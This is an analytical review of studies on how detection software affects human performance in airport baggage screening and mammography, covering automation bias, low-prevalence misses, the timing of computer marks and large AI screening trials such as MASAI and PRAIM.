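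TIP also works only if the fictional threats look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 TIP images from their own airport. The sample included extra images that screeners had missed, and after a correction for this, 34% of the images looked unrealistic. In some, the bomb appeared to pass through the heel of a shoe. In others, a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. The problem affected 65% of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat in a bag, so airports could fix much of it by planting more threats in bags.

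Screeners at that airport caught 88% of the fictional threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues think the rate for real threats would be lower, because unrealistic images are generally easier to spot. They consider the TIP rate more useful for comparing screeners, since those who do well on TIP also do well in a separate certification test.

Covert tests, in which undercover staff try to carry banned items through a checkpoint, have found much higher miss rates than TIP's 12%. The highest published rate for American screeners is 95%, cited in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) quotes an American government figure of 68% from 2001. These rates aren't directly comparable with TIP's, because undercover staff can choose the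 hiding place most likely to work and may get past the body scanner or the hand search as well as the X-ray. But unlike TIP, covert tests measure how screeners perform when test items are as rare as real ones and they don't expect an on-screen message to confirm a catch.

### Help from software

Chavaillaz and colleagues tested whether software that finds weapons helps most where people are weakest. They had 30 certified screeners and 30 students look for guns and knives in 265 images, half of which contained one. Half of each group had an aid that they could turn off, set to put a red frame around the whole bag as a general warning, or set to frame the exact location of a suspected weapon. The aid was 75% reliable. It never missed a weapon, but it sometimes raised a false alarm or framed a harmless object in a bag that also held a weapon.

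The aid raised the students' sensitivity (d′) from 1.15 to 1.49, but the professionals' sensitivity was essentially unchanged, at 2.29 without it and 2.33 with it. The share of weapons the students located correctly also rose, from 42% to 57%. However, guns and knives are fairly easy for professionals to detect, and Chavaillaz and colleagues cite earlier work in which an aid did help professionals detect explosives.

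The professionals agreed with 76% of the aid's alarms and the students with 58%. The professionals' rate was close to the aid's reliability, and Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that experience had taught them how far to trust it. That may be right, but good screeners who ignored the aid would agree with about as many of its alarms, because they would reject the bags with weapons and clear the others.

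A better aid can make a less experienced person perform worse. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) gave 45 novices an aid that labelled each bag as a whole "threat item" or "no threat" and was right 85% of the time. The novices glimpsed each image briefly, then explored it by moving a small window with the mouse, which let the researchers record how much of the bag they had searched. Some had ten seconds per bag and others had five.

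Accuracy was 88.3% without the aid and 86.3% with it. The aid did not change people's sensitivity but made them more willing to reject bags, which is consistent with its raising eight false alarms for every miss. People also searched less when they had the aid, uncovering less of the harmless bags before clearing them. The aid missed only two weapons per person in the experiment, too few to show how often a shorter search would let such a weapon through.

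Time pressure had a bigger effect. Averaged over both conditions, people were right 90.4% of the time when they had ten seconds and 83.7% when they had five. The group with five seconds would have done slightly better by always following the aid, while the group with ten seconds would have done worse. Neither group seems to have adjusted to this, since the aid's effect did not differ significantly between them. An aid's reliability means little without a comparison to how accurate the screeners at that checkpoint are unaided, at their actual working speed.

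The choice between a general warning and an exact mark is still fairly open. Most people in the Chavaillaz experiment preferred the exact mark, but they chose their own settings, so the results do not show which was better. An exact mark reduces searching and helps novices who don't know what a weapon looks like in X-rays. But it may also lead a screener to overlook a second, unmarked weapon, a risk radiologists know well from computer marks on mammograms. A general warning, such as a frame around the whole bag, leaves the search to the screener, which takes longer.

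### Who may clear an alarm

When software raises an alarm, an airport can let the inspector overrule it or send the bag straight to a hand search. Huang and colleagues, who work for a research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security and a security company, compared these two rules using 33,819 images from checkpoints at a hub airport. More than 100 inspectors had already cleared or rejected the bags during normal work. The researchers ran their own detection software on the same images and combined its decisions with the inspectors' afterwards, so the comparison does not show how an inspector would respond to an alarm.

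A screening expert then reviewed the images and judged that 8,627 contained contraband. The inspectors and the machine both caught 7,448 of these. The machine missed 339 that the inspectors caught, and the inspectors missed 840 that the machine caught. The machine caught more contraband overall but also raised many more false alarms, 4,952 against the inspectors' 1,224. Both false alarm counts include the same 479 bags.

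Adding the machine's alarms to the inspectors' decisions would therefore catch 840 more items and reject 4,473 more harmless bags, about five for each item gained. Adding the inspectors' rejections to the machine's alarms would catch 339 more items and reject 745 more harmless bags, about two for each item gained.

In the policy Huang and colleagues call "Reject-priority", the machine's alarms are final and inspectors check only the bags it clears. In "Clear-priority", the machine's clearances are final and inspectors check only the bags it flags, so this policy is flagged-only review.

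| Arrangement | Contraband caught | Harmless bags rejected | Images for inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors alone | 7,787 (90.3%) | 1,224 | 33,819 |
| Machine alone | 8,288 (96.1%) | 4,952 | 0 |
| Every alarm stands | 8,627 (100%) | 5,697 | 20,579 |
| Inspectors may clear alarms, as published | 8,288 (96.1%) | 479 | 13,240 |
| Inspectors may clear alarms, using their recorded decisions | 7,448 (86.3%) | 479 | 13,240 |

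The last row corrects the figure published by Huang and colleagues. They credit the Clear-priority rule with all 8,288 items that the machine flagged, but the inspectors had cleared 840 of those bags. If the inspectors cleared those bags again, the arrangement would catch only 7,448 items, fewer than the inspectors caught alone. An alarm might prompt them to look harder and catch some of the 840, so the true figure probably lies between the two rows. The published figure assumes that inspectors never clear a correct alarm but still clear 4,473 false ones.

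The 100% is doubtful as well. The published table has no row for contraband that both the inspectors and the machine missed, so a bag counts as harmless if both let it through. If their misses were independent, we would expect about 38 such items (339 × 840 ÷ 7,448), and more if the same items are hard for both. One expert looked again at the images of 19,495 bags that both had cleared and found no contraband. The expert quite possibly missed some too, because the check used the same X-rays and nobody opened the bags for it.

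About a quarter of the images contained contraband, most of it mundane. Power banks accounted for 82% of the inspectors' rejections, while knives, tools, alcohol, mercury and other rare items together made up 1.6%. The software was worse than the inspectors at recognising these rare items. The dataset is good evidence about finding power banks but not about finding weapons.

Huang and colleagues recommend Reject-priority for airports and Clear-priority for busy places such as rush-hour metro stations. By their figures, Reject-priority cuts the time spent on images from 11,928 minutes to 7,328. But it sends 5,313 more bags to a hand search than the inspectors did, and those figures don't include the time spent on the extra searches. If each takes more than about 52 seconds, Reject-priority increases the total time.

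Reject-priority has another drawback that a comparison on paper can't measure. The inspectors screened a stream of bags in which one in four contained contraband. Once the machine removes everything it flags, the queue contains 339 known items in 20,579 bags, or 1.6%. At about that prevalence, laboratory volunteers miss 30–40% of targets, so inspectors would probably not catch all 339. Planting fictional threats in the queue might keep them looking, provided the threats resembled items the machine tends to miss.

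## Computer marks on mammograms

A person reading mammograms may overlook an unmarked cancer, just as a baggage screener may overlook an unmarked second weapon. A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast, and a screening examination usually includes two views of each breast. The reader, who may be a radiologist or a specially trained radiographer, decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Fewer than 1% of these examinations show a cancer, so readers face the same low-prevalence effect as baggage screeners.

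Computer-aided detection (CAD) software analyses the mammogram and marks each spot that might be a cancer, for example with a small red box. The reader still sees the whole image, so this is full review with flags. The promise was that readers would search as thoroughly as before and the marks would point out anything they had overlooked, so CAD could only add to the number of cancers found. That does not hold if the marks change how readers search.

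### How a mark shortens a search

A computer mark on a mammogram draws the reader's eye almost automatically. The reader decides whether the marked spot is a cancer, then chooses how much of the rest of the image to search. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* reviews evidence that people remember poorly which parts of an image they have already examined, so they can't just search until they have covered everything. They stop when further searching seems unlikely to find anything, and a mark can make them stop sooner.

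In 2012, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe tracked people's eyes during a search in which red circles sometimes surrounded the target and sometimes something harmless. People looked at less of the image when it had circles, and when a circle was in the wrong place, they were more likely to miss a target elsewhere. They did not answer faster, so it remained unclear whether they were giving up early or spending their time on the wrong spot.

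Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, tested early quitting directly. They had 163 people, nearly all recruited online, look for a letter T among Ls on a hazy background that imitated breast tissue. A third of the images contained a T. One group saw no circles. For another group, a red circle surrounded the T in 75% of the images that had one and surrounded an L in the other 25%. The third group had an unreliable circle, which surrounded the T in 25% of those images and an L in the other 75%. In both groups with circles, half of the images without a T had a circle around an L.

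| | No circles | Reliable circle | Unreliable circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ts found when the circle was on the T | – | 89% | 84% |
| Ts found when the circle was on an L | – | 42% | 62% |
| All Ts found | 63% | 78% | 67% |
| Time taken to clear an image with no T but a circle | – | 3.3 s | 4.5 s |
| Time taken to clear an image with no T and no circle | 4.4 s | 3.5 s | 4.4 s |

The reliable circle helped overall, but when it was in the wrong place, people missed a third of the Ts they would otherwise have found. They also spent about a second less on images without a T. Much of that was a general habit, because they hurried even with no circle on the screen, though slightly more with one.

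People had some reason to quit early. By design, when the reliable circle was on an L, there was a T elsewhere in only 20% of cases, compared with 43% for the unreliable circle. Asked afterwards, people guessed 23% and 37%. (Moher and colleagues compare these guesses with 12.5% and 37.5%, but those are shares of all the images with circles, including those where the circle was right.) People had a fair idea of the odds and searched accordingly. That is reasonable when nothing depends on finding a T, but a woman with an unmarked cancer would want the reader to keep looking.

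Radiologists can search less of a mammogram and still judge it more accurately. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 breast screening radiologists as they read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, with and without a current AI program. With the program, the radiologists' gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, but they looked at the cancers for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4. The chance that they would rate a mammogram with cancer as more suspicious than one without rose from 93% to 97%. If the software usually points to the right place, it is efficient to concentrate there. But these results are averages over all the cancers, so they show little about how radiologists did on the few that the software missed.

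### Cancers the software failed to mark

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), 20 British readers read 60 new cases with marks from R2 ImageChecker, a program they already knew from an earlier trial. Thirty of the cases had cancer. The researchers had chosen these 30 so that the software failed on 20 of them, and they did not warn the readers. The software made no marks on nine of those 20 cancers and marked only the wrong places on the other 11.

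The readers recalled 52% of the women with cancer. This rate was so low that the researchers wondered whether the cases were too hard, and they asked 19 other readers to judge the same mammograms without the marks.

| Cancers | Recalled by readers with marks | Recalled by readers without marks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| 11 marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 with no marks | 21% | 46% |
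| All 30 | 52% | 68% |

Six experienced readers went over the cancers again, this time knowing where they were, and from their judgements the researchers concluded that six cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Excluding those six, readers using the software recalled 33% of the cancers it had not marked, while readers without it recalled 54% of the same cancers.

The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, which weakens this comparison. The group with marks also did worse on the correctly marked cancers, where the software should have helped. That difference was not statistically significant, but if it reflects a real difference between the groups, the software accounts for about 16 of the 25 percentage points lost on unmarked cancers, which is still a large effect.

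Readers had good reason to be reassured when a mammogram had no marks. Alberdi and colleagues cite an evaluation in which R2 ImageChecker marked about 90% of cancers but put an average of two marks on every case. Suppose a program marks nine of the ten cancers among 1,000 women and 70% of the healthy women's mammograms. A marked mammogram then has a 1.3% chance of showing cancer, barely more than the 1% chance before the program ran, while an unmarked one has a chance of about 0.3%. Although the software was built to draw attention to cancers, it is more useful for ruling them out, and readers can learn this from experience.

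A reader who relies on the software's marks may stop searching too soon. A reader may also see a cancer, be unsure about it, and dismiss it because the software didn't mark it. Alberdi and colleagues suspected that both happened. The software's designers meant it only to help readers notice things, so using it to settle doubts was an understandable misuse.

A newer eye-tracking experiment suggests that the second explanation matters. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten readers from the British screening programme judge 60 cases without AI, then again six weeks later with a current commercial program. On the 14 cancers the program missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. They also searched slightly less, with fixations (pauses of the gaze) falling from 0.47 to 0.44 per second. That change seems too small to explain the drop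 in detection unless readers also judged what they saw differently.

The same readers got better at clearing the 14 healthy cases that the program had wrongly marked, from a median of 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these cases. Six of the ten readers would have recalled the woman when working alone, but only two would have with the program, even though it had put three marks on the images. The program gave those marks suspicion scores of only 10 to 35 out of 100, which may have reassured the readers.

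Alternatively, the readers may have become more reluctant to recall anyone by the second round, which would lower both detection and false alarms. Every reader did the unaided round first, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the program from the effect of the order. The readers were also new to working with AI, a limitation Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*.

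### Wrong ratings and experienced radiologists

Software can also influence a judgement without marking anything. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram was shown with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. According to Physician's Weekly (2023), the first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system before it began to make mistakes.

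When the supposed AI was wrong, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists all gave significantly fewer correct ratings (Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*). Long experience did not fully protect them, although the professional baggage screeners in the last section hardly changed their performance when given an aid. But unlike a frame around a suspected gun, a rating offers an answer to the question the radiologist is trying to settle, and gives no particular spot to check it against.

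### When to show the marks

One remedy is to hold back the marks until the reader has searched the image unaided. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, compared three timings for the marks, using students trained to spot a few kinds of cancer. Kunar had added cancers to 10% of the real mammograms they searched. On the mammograms with cancer, the simulated software marked the cancer in 60%, marked the wrong place in 20% and made no mark in 20%. It also marked a quarter of the mammograms without cancer.

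Each experiment had 20 participants, who judged 1,000 mammograms with marks shown from the start and another 1,000 under a different arrangement. For the other 1,000, participants in the first experiment answered without marks and could then ask to see them. Those in the second always saw the marks after answering, which is person-first review.

| Experiment | When the marks appeared | Cancers missed | False alarms |
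|---|---|---|---|
| First | From the start | 26% | 30% |
| First | On request | 32% | 17% |
| Second | From the start | 29% | No significant difference |
| Second | Always, after a first answer | 21% | No significant difference |

People who had to request the marks did poorly at finding cancers, mainly because they rarely asked. They requested marks on 34% of the mammograms, and not significantly more often when there was a cancer. The basic difficulty with help on request is that someone who has overlooked a cancer has no particular reason to ask. The false-alarm rate was lower because people could not be misled by marks they never saw.

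Other research has found more favorable results for this arrangement. *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* describes a workstation where readers click on a suspicious spot to see the software's assessment of it, if there is one. Such a system can help a reader interpret a doubtful spot but can't reveal one the reader never noticed. Kunar also cites a study by Hupse and colleagues in which interactive marks worked better than automatic ones, but cancers were common in that study and readers saw some of the mammograms more than once.

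Person-first review reduced misses overall, but the whole advantage came from cancers where the software put its mark in the wrong place. When the software marked the cancer correctly, people missed 11% of cancers with person-first review and 6% when they saw the marks from the start. Kunar suggests that people who have already answered "no cancer" tend to defend that answer and dismiss the mark. When there was no mark, the two arrangements did not differ significantly.

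Kunar attributes this advantage to people trusting the mark and changing their answer to "cancer". The second answer took only about half a second, too little time for another careful search. Participants pressed a key for "present" or "absent" without indicating a location, so someone persuaded by a mark on healthy tissue would get credit for finding a cancer elsewhere. But if trusting the marks explained the result, person-first review should also have produced more false alarms on healthy mammograms with marks, and it did not. At least part of the advantage probably came from the first reading, when there was no misplaced mark to distract people from the real cancer.

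The advantage of an unaided first reading also depends on how often the software is wrong. Based on the published averages, the advantage would disappear once the software correctly marked somewhere between 74% and 85% of cancers, depending on whether those averages give equal weight to each image or to each kind of image. If the software correctly marked 90% of cancers, people would miss fewer cancers when shown the marks from the start. This calculation assumes that people would respond to better software in the same way, but they probably wouldn't. Moher and colleagues found that people search less when marks are more reliable, which would make an unaided first reading more valuable.

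### Is the first reading careless?

Du-Crow and colleagues object that readers who know the marks are coming may rely on them and do the first reading less thoroughly. In their eye-tracking study, people looked at less of the image before seeing the marks than they did without the software. Kunar answers that person-first review still found more cancers.

Both findings can be true, because Du-Crow and colleagues compared the first reading with unaided reading, while Kunar compared person-first review with showing marks from the start. A slightly careless first reading could be worse than unaided reading but still better than reading with marks from the start. Kunar's results also give the objection some support. When the software doesn't mark a cancer, only the person can find it, and person-first review was no better in those cases.

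The readers in Alberdi and colleagues' study were told to look at the films in the normal way before looking at the marks, and they still recalled few of the unmarked cancers. But they did not have to record an answer before seeing the marks. Recording a first answer is a stronger safeguard, because a clinic could then measure how many cancers each reader finds unaided and notice if the number falls.

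American rules required radiologists to read the mammogram without CAD before turning it on, and some people still recommend this order for newer software. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane calls this order the easiest protection available against anchoring on the machine's answer.

### Warning the reader

Telling readers that the software makes mistakes would take even less effort. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) tested this in three experiments with 40 people each. In each experiment, half the participants read a message about the benefits of the marks and half read a warning about the software's mistakes.

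A mild warning that marks could cause people to miss a cancer if used incorrectly made no difference. In the next experiment, Kunar and Watson gave a stronger warning, telling people that marks were often incorrect and that they should ignore them. When a mark was in the wrong place, people who had read this warning missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms than those told to use the marks. When the mark was right, the two groups did equally well. But half of the mammograms in that experiment contained a cancer. When Kunar and Watson reduced the share to 10%, the strong warning still cut false alarms but no longer significantly reduced misses.

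Skitka's flight-simulator training had the same limit, probably because people who have been warned have a reason to doubt a mark in front of them but still don't know where else to look.

Every group also received a message, so part of the difference may come from the encouragement given to the other half rather than from the warning. Even people told to ignore the marks were still influenced by them, and a hospital that has paid for the software is unlikely to give its radiologists that instruction. More precise information may not help either. *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* tested people with and without information about the software's accuracy, and reports that the information made their decisions worse.

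### The American record of older CAD

The United States adopted CAD on a large scale before most of these experiments. Regulators approved it and insurers paid for it, at a cost Kunar puts at over $400 million a year. Most screening under Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, came to use it.

Studies including Fenton and colleagues (2007) and Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared screening with and without CAD in ordinary American practice to see whether it was worth the money. They found that CAD did little or nothing to increase the number of cancers detected. Pesapane notes that such studies covered hundreds of thousands of women, and blames the results on both the software and how radiologists read mammograms with it.

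In these comparisons, unlike in the laboratory, the readers were practising radiologists, cancers were as rare as they really are, and mistakes had consequences for patients. The comparisons are good evidence of what clinics gained on average by buying CAD, but weaker evidence that CAD caused any difference, because nobody randomly assigned women to one kind of reading and clinics that bought the software may have differed in other ways. Missed cancers are also hard to count in ordinary practice, since they are found only if the woman develops symptoms or a later scan shows them.

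An overall result also can't show whether the marks had no effect or had two effects that cancelled out. Suppose the software marks 80% of cancers, and with the marks readers find 5 percentage points more of those but 20 points fewer of the rest. The total number found doesn't change. Something like this seems to have happened in the British trial that preceded Alberdi and colleagues' experiment. CAD made no significant difference to the average performance of the trial's 50 readers, but individual readers made different decisions on the same case with and without it about 28% of the time. Some of that was ordinary inconsistency, but a later analysis, reported by AuntMinnieEurope, found both helpful and harmful effects, which depended on the reader's skill and the difficulty of the case.

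If the American results also combined gains and losses, a program that marked more cancers could do better even if readers searched no more carefully, because readers would have to find fewer cancers without its help.

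## AI in cancer screening programmes

Older CAD software could only suggest where on a mammogram to look. Newer AI programs also score the whole mammogram for how likely it is to show cancer. A screening programme can use that score to decide which mammograms a person should read and how many people should read each one.

### One reader, two readers or none

In most European programmes, two people read every mammogram. In Germany, two radiologists read independently, and if either suspects cancer, a panel that includes both of them and a head radiologist decides whether to recall the woman (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). In southern Sweden, the second reader sees the first reader's assessment, and either can refer a difficult case to a panel of two.

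A second reading of each mammogram finds few additional cancers. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about one for every 2,300 extra readings. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, so programmes have a strong reason to use software for some of this work.

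One option is to replace one of the two readers with AI. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a simulation using Google's software and British mammograms, in which reading time fell by 32% and the number of cancers found rose by 17.7%. But when the researchers ran the software at 12 working sites, the threshold for a flag needed resetting because the new mammograms differed from the old ones.

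AI can also score mammograms to determine which ones get a second reader. A person still reads every mammogram.

Letting AI clear the lowest-risk mammograms without anyone reading them saves the most reading work. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* gives an idea of the risk, though its sample had far more cancers than usual. The lowest of ten AI scores covered 22% of the examinations but only 3 of the 949 cancers that radiologists had found at screening. It also covered 23 of the 305 interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Radiologists had missed those 23 too, so automatic clearing would have lost only three cancers, but it would also have removed any chance of a more careful reader finding the other 23.

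### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on choosing between one reader and two comes from MASAI, a randomised trial at four Swedish screening sites. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading without AI.

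In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read each examination scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10. The program also labelled the riskiest 1% as extra high risk, and readers were to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Readers could see the score from the start, in their list of cases and beside the image. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots and rated each one from 1 to 98. These marks were hidden at first, and readers were supposed to turn them on at the end of the reading. The review was therefore person-first for the marks but not for the score.

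The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read, so the same 16 radiologists read mammograms from both groups.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results after two years of follow-up. The table combines them with earlier figures from Hernström and colleagues. False alarms are women who were recalled but did not have cancer.

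| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

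In the AI group, about nine in ten women no longer had a second reader. Radiologists in that group did 44% fewer readings, yet found 76 more cancers and raised only seven more false alarms.

The result for interval cancers, the trial's main outcome, is less decisive. They were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to count AI as "non-inferior" if interval cancers rose by no more than 20%, and the trial narrowly ruled out a larger increase. It therefore showed that programmes can drop many second readings without a large rise in missed cancers, but it did not show that AI reduces the number missed.

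The gain in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Gommers and colleagues' rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. Sensitivity is the share of screen-detected and interval cancers found at screening, which was 80.5% (338 of 420) in the AI group and 73.8% (262 of 355) in the other. The AI group had 65 more cancers in total, although random assignment should have made the groups nearly equal. Some of that difference may be chance. The rest would be cancers that would have appeared after the two years, or never, if screening had not found them.

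Detecting a cancer that would never have caused trouble raises the sensitivity figure but leads to treatment the woman didn't need. The types of cancer found are fairly reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, meaning they had begun to spread into surrounding tissue, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, still confined to where they started, and none of that increase was in the lowest grade. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes this as a sign of genuine benefit. Later screening rounds should provide a better test, because cancers found early should not appear in them.

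### Sorting changes the queue

In MASAI, the AI group had the score, the marks, the instruction to recall the riskiest 1%, and a different number of readers. The trial therefore shows that the combination worked, but not which parts were responsible.

Sorting by risk may also have helped by concentrating the cancers in a small group. In earlier studies of the same software, 87–90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10, the top score. Suppose 5 women in 1,000 have a cancer that a reader could find. The 100 women with the top score would include about 4.4 of them, or one in every 23 women in that group. The other 900 women would include about 0.6, or one in 1,500.

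The baggage experiments showed that people detect a larger share of targets when targets are common. Radiologists may therefore have searched better on the high-risk list than in an ordinary queue, and worse on the low-risk list, where each woman had only one reader. This trade-off is favourable as long as the software puts nearly all the cancers in the high-risk list.

Better software may not help much with the cancers that radiologists miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers radiologists found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the version used in MASAI. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, the share stayed at about 45%.

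### PRAIM and the warning after a reading

The German PRAIM study was much larger, with 461,818 women at 12 sites, but it was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use a viewer with AI, and a woman counted in the AI group if at least one of her two readers had used that viewer. The research team (Eisemann and colleagues) included staff of the company that sells the software.

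The AI tagged 57% of examinations as "normal", and readers saw this tag in their case list. It rated another 1.5% as highly suspicious, but displayed a warning only if the reader called the examination normal. The warning showed the suspicious area and prompted the reader to reconsider. The remaining examinations, for which the AI's result was uncertain, had no tag or warning.

Letting radiologists choose their viewer caused a serious bias. Some used the AI viewer to get quickly through the examinations tagged normal, then switched back to their old software for the rest because it had better zoom and made it easier to share notes with colleagues who didn't use AI. As a result, the AI group contained too many healthy women.

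Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this afterwards. They estimated how likely each pair of readers was to use AI on an examination, given whether it had the normal tag, and gave the most weight to examinations where that chance was close to even. Before the correction, readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group. After the correction, the figures were 6.7 and 5.7, a difference of 17.6%. The recall rate was slightly lower with AI, at 37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3.

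More than half of the reported gain therefore depends on the correction. A check with a made-up treatment found almost no remaining bias, but it had a wide margin of error. The correction may also have missed some of the difference between the groups, because it distinguished only "normal" from "not normal". In the published counts, among examinations without the normal tag, the AI rated 3.7% as highly suspicious in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group. About 60% of the gain were in situ cancers, a larger share than in MASAI, so overtreatment is a bigger worry.

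The warnings provide more direct evidence. They appeared in 2,233 examinations, and readers changed their minds in just under half (1,077). Those changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. Some would have been, but each woman had a second reader who might have spotted the cancer anyway. Readers who know that a warning will catch their mistakes may also make more of them. It is also unclear how many of the 1,156 warnings that readers rejected were for cancers.

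The normal tag may have led readers to miss some cancers. Readers in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations with the tag, or one in about 7,700. Readers in the control group found 25 among 107,164, or one in about 4,300. At that rate, the AI group would have found 36. The numbers are small and the groups were not randomly assigned, but the difference is consistent with readers searching less carefully after seeing "normal". Readers in the AI group spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds on those without an AI label. Even so, a loss of 16 cancers would be far smaller than the gain from the warnings.

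Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the examinations the AI tagged normal, the number of readings would have fallen by 57%. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, instead of the 17.6% observed. Radiologists in the AI group recalled 1,905 women whose examinations had the tag and found 20 cancers among them. On these figures, human review of the lowest-risk images produces more false alarms than cancer diagnoses.

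### When only the AI is suspicious

A flag leads to a diagnosis only if people act on it. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study that Dembrower and colleagues published in 2023, tested this by adding AI to ordinary double reading. In the design described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set threshold, the mammogram went to a panel even when both radiologists had passed it.

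Since all three readers judged every woman, the researchers could compare several arrangements on the same mammograms. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI and one radiologist together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, and AI alone found 2% fewer. Either difference could be due to chance. The name "AI alone" is slightly misleading, because this was flagged-only review, in which a panel of people still made the final decision.

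Eisemann and colleagues report that replacing one radiologist with AI also lowered the recall rate by 4%. The panel was essential to this because it could dismiss a flag before the woman heard about it. But it could also dismiss a correct flag, and it has some reason to side with two colleagues who have just judged the scan normal.

PRAIM's figures show how much panels might gain from giving the AI's assessments more weight. When a reader had accepted the AI's warning, the panel recalled 50% of the women, and 38% of those recalled had cancer. When a reader was suspicious of an examination that the AI had tagged normal, the panel recalled 24%, and only 1% of those recalled had cancer. The comparison favours the AI somewhat, because a reader had already dismissed the less convincing warnings. Still, panels recalled far more women on a reader's suspicion alone than the results justified.

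### Radiologists who did not gain from AI

In these studies, AI changed who read an image or when a warning appeared. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether radiologists make better judgements after seeing the AI's assessment. On average, they did not.

In one experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Depending on the experimental condition, they saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's estimated probability of each disease, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results, which the AI had not used. For each disease, the radiologists estimated the probability themselves and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covered two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs,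 and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

Few of these findings have a definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining the AI's assessments with a typical radiologist's would have been more accurate still.

When the radiologists saw the AI's estimate, their own moved about 18% closer to it, but their average accuracy did not improve and they took 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history brought their answers 4% closer to the specialists'. This modest gain shows that people can contribute something the AI lacks.

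Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI rated a disease as very unlikely, and less accurate when its estimate was in the uncertain middle range. The AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure but hurt those who had been confident, usually correctly, that nothing was wrong.

### Counting the same evidence twice

More information should not make an ideal reasoner less accurate. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how radiologists changed their minds:

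log(odds with AI) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds without AI)

Odds are the probability that the disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The strength of the AI's evidence is how much more often it gives a particular estimate to patients with the disease than to patients without it. A radiologist who combined the two sources correctly would give the AI's evidence (b) and their own opinion (d) a weight of 1 each. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI much too little weight compared with their own opinion. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

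The harm arose because radiologists treated the AI's assessment as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray. They also gave the AI's advice too little weight, but that alone can't explain the harm, because a person who underweights good advice still moves in the right direction, just not far enough.

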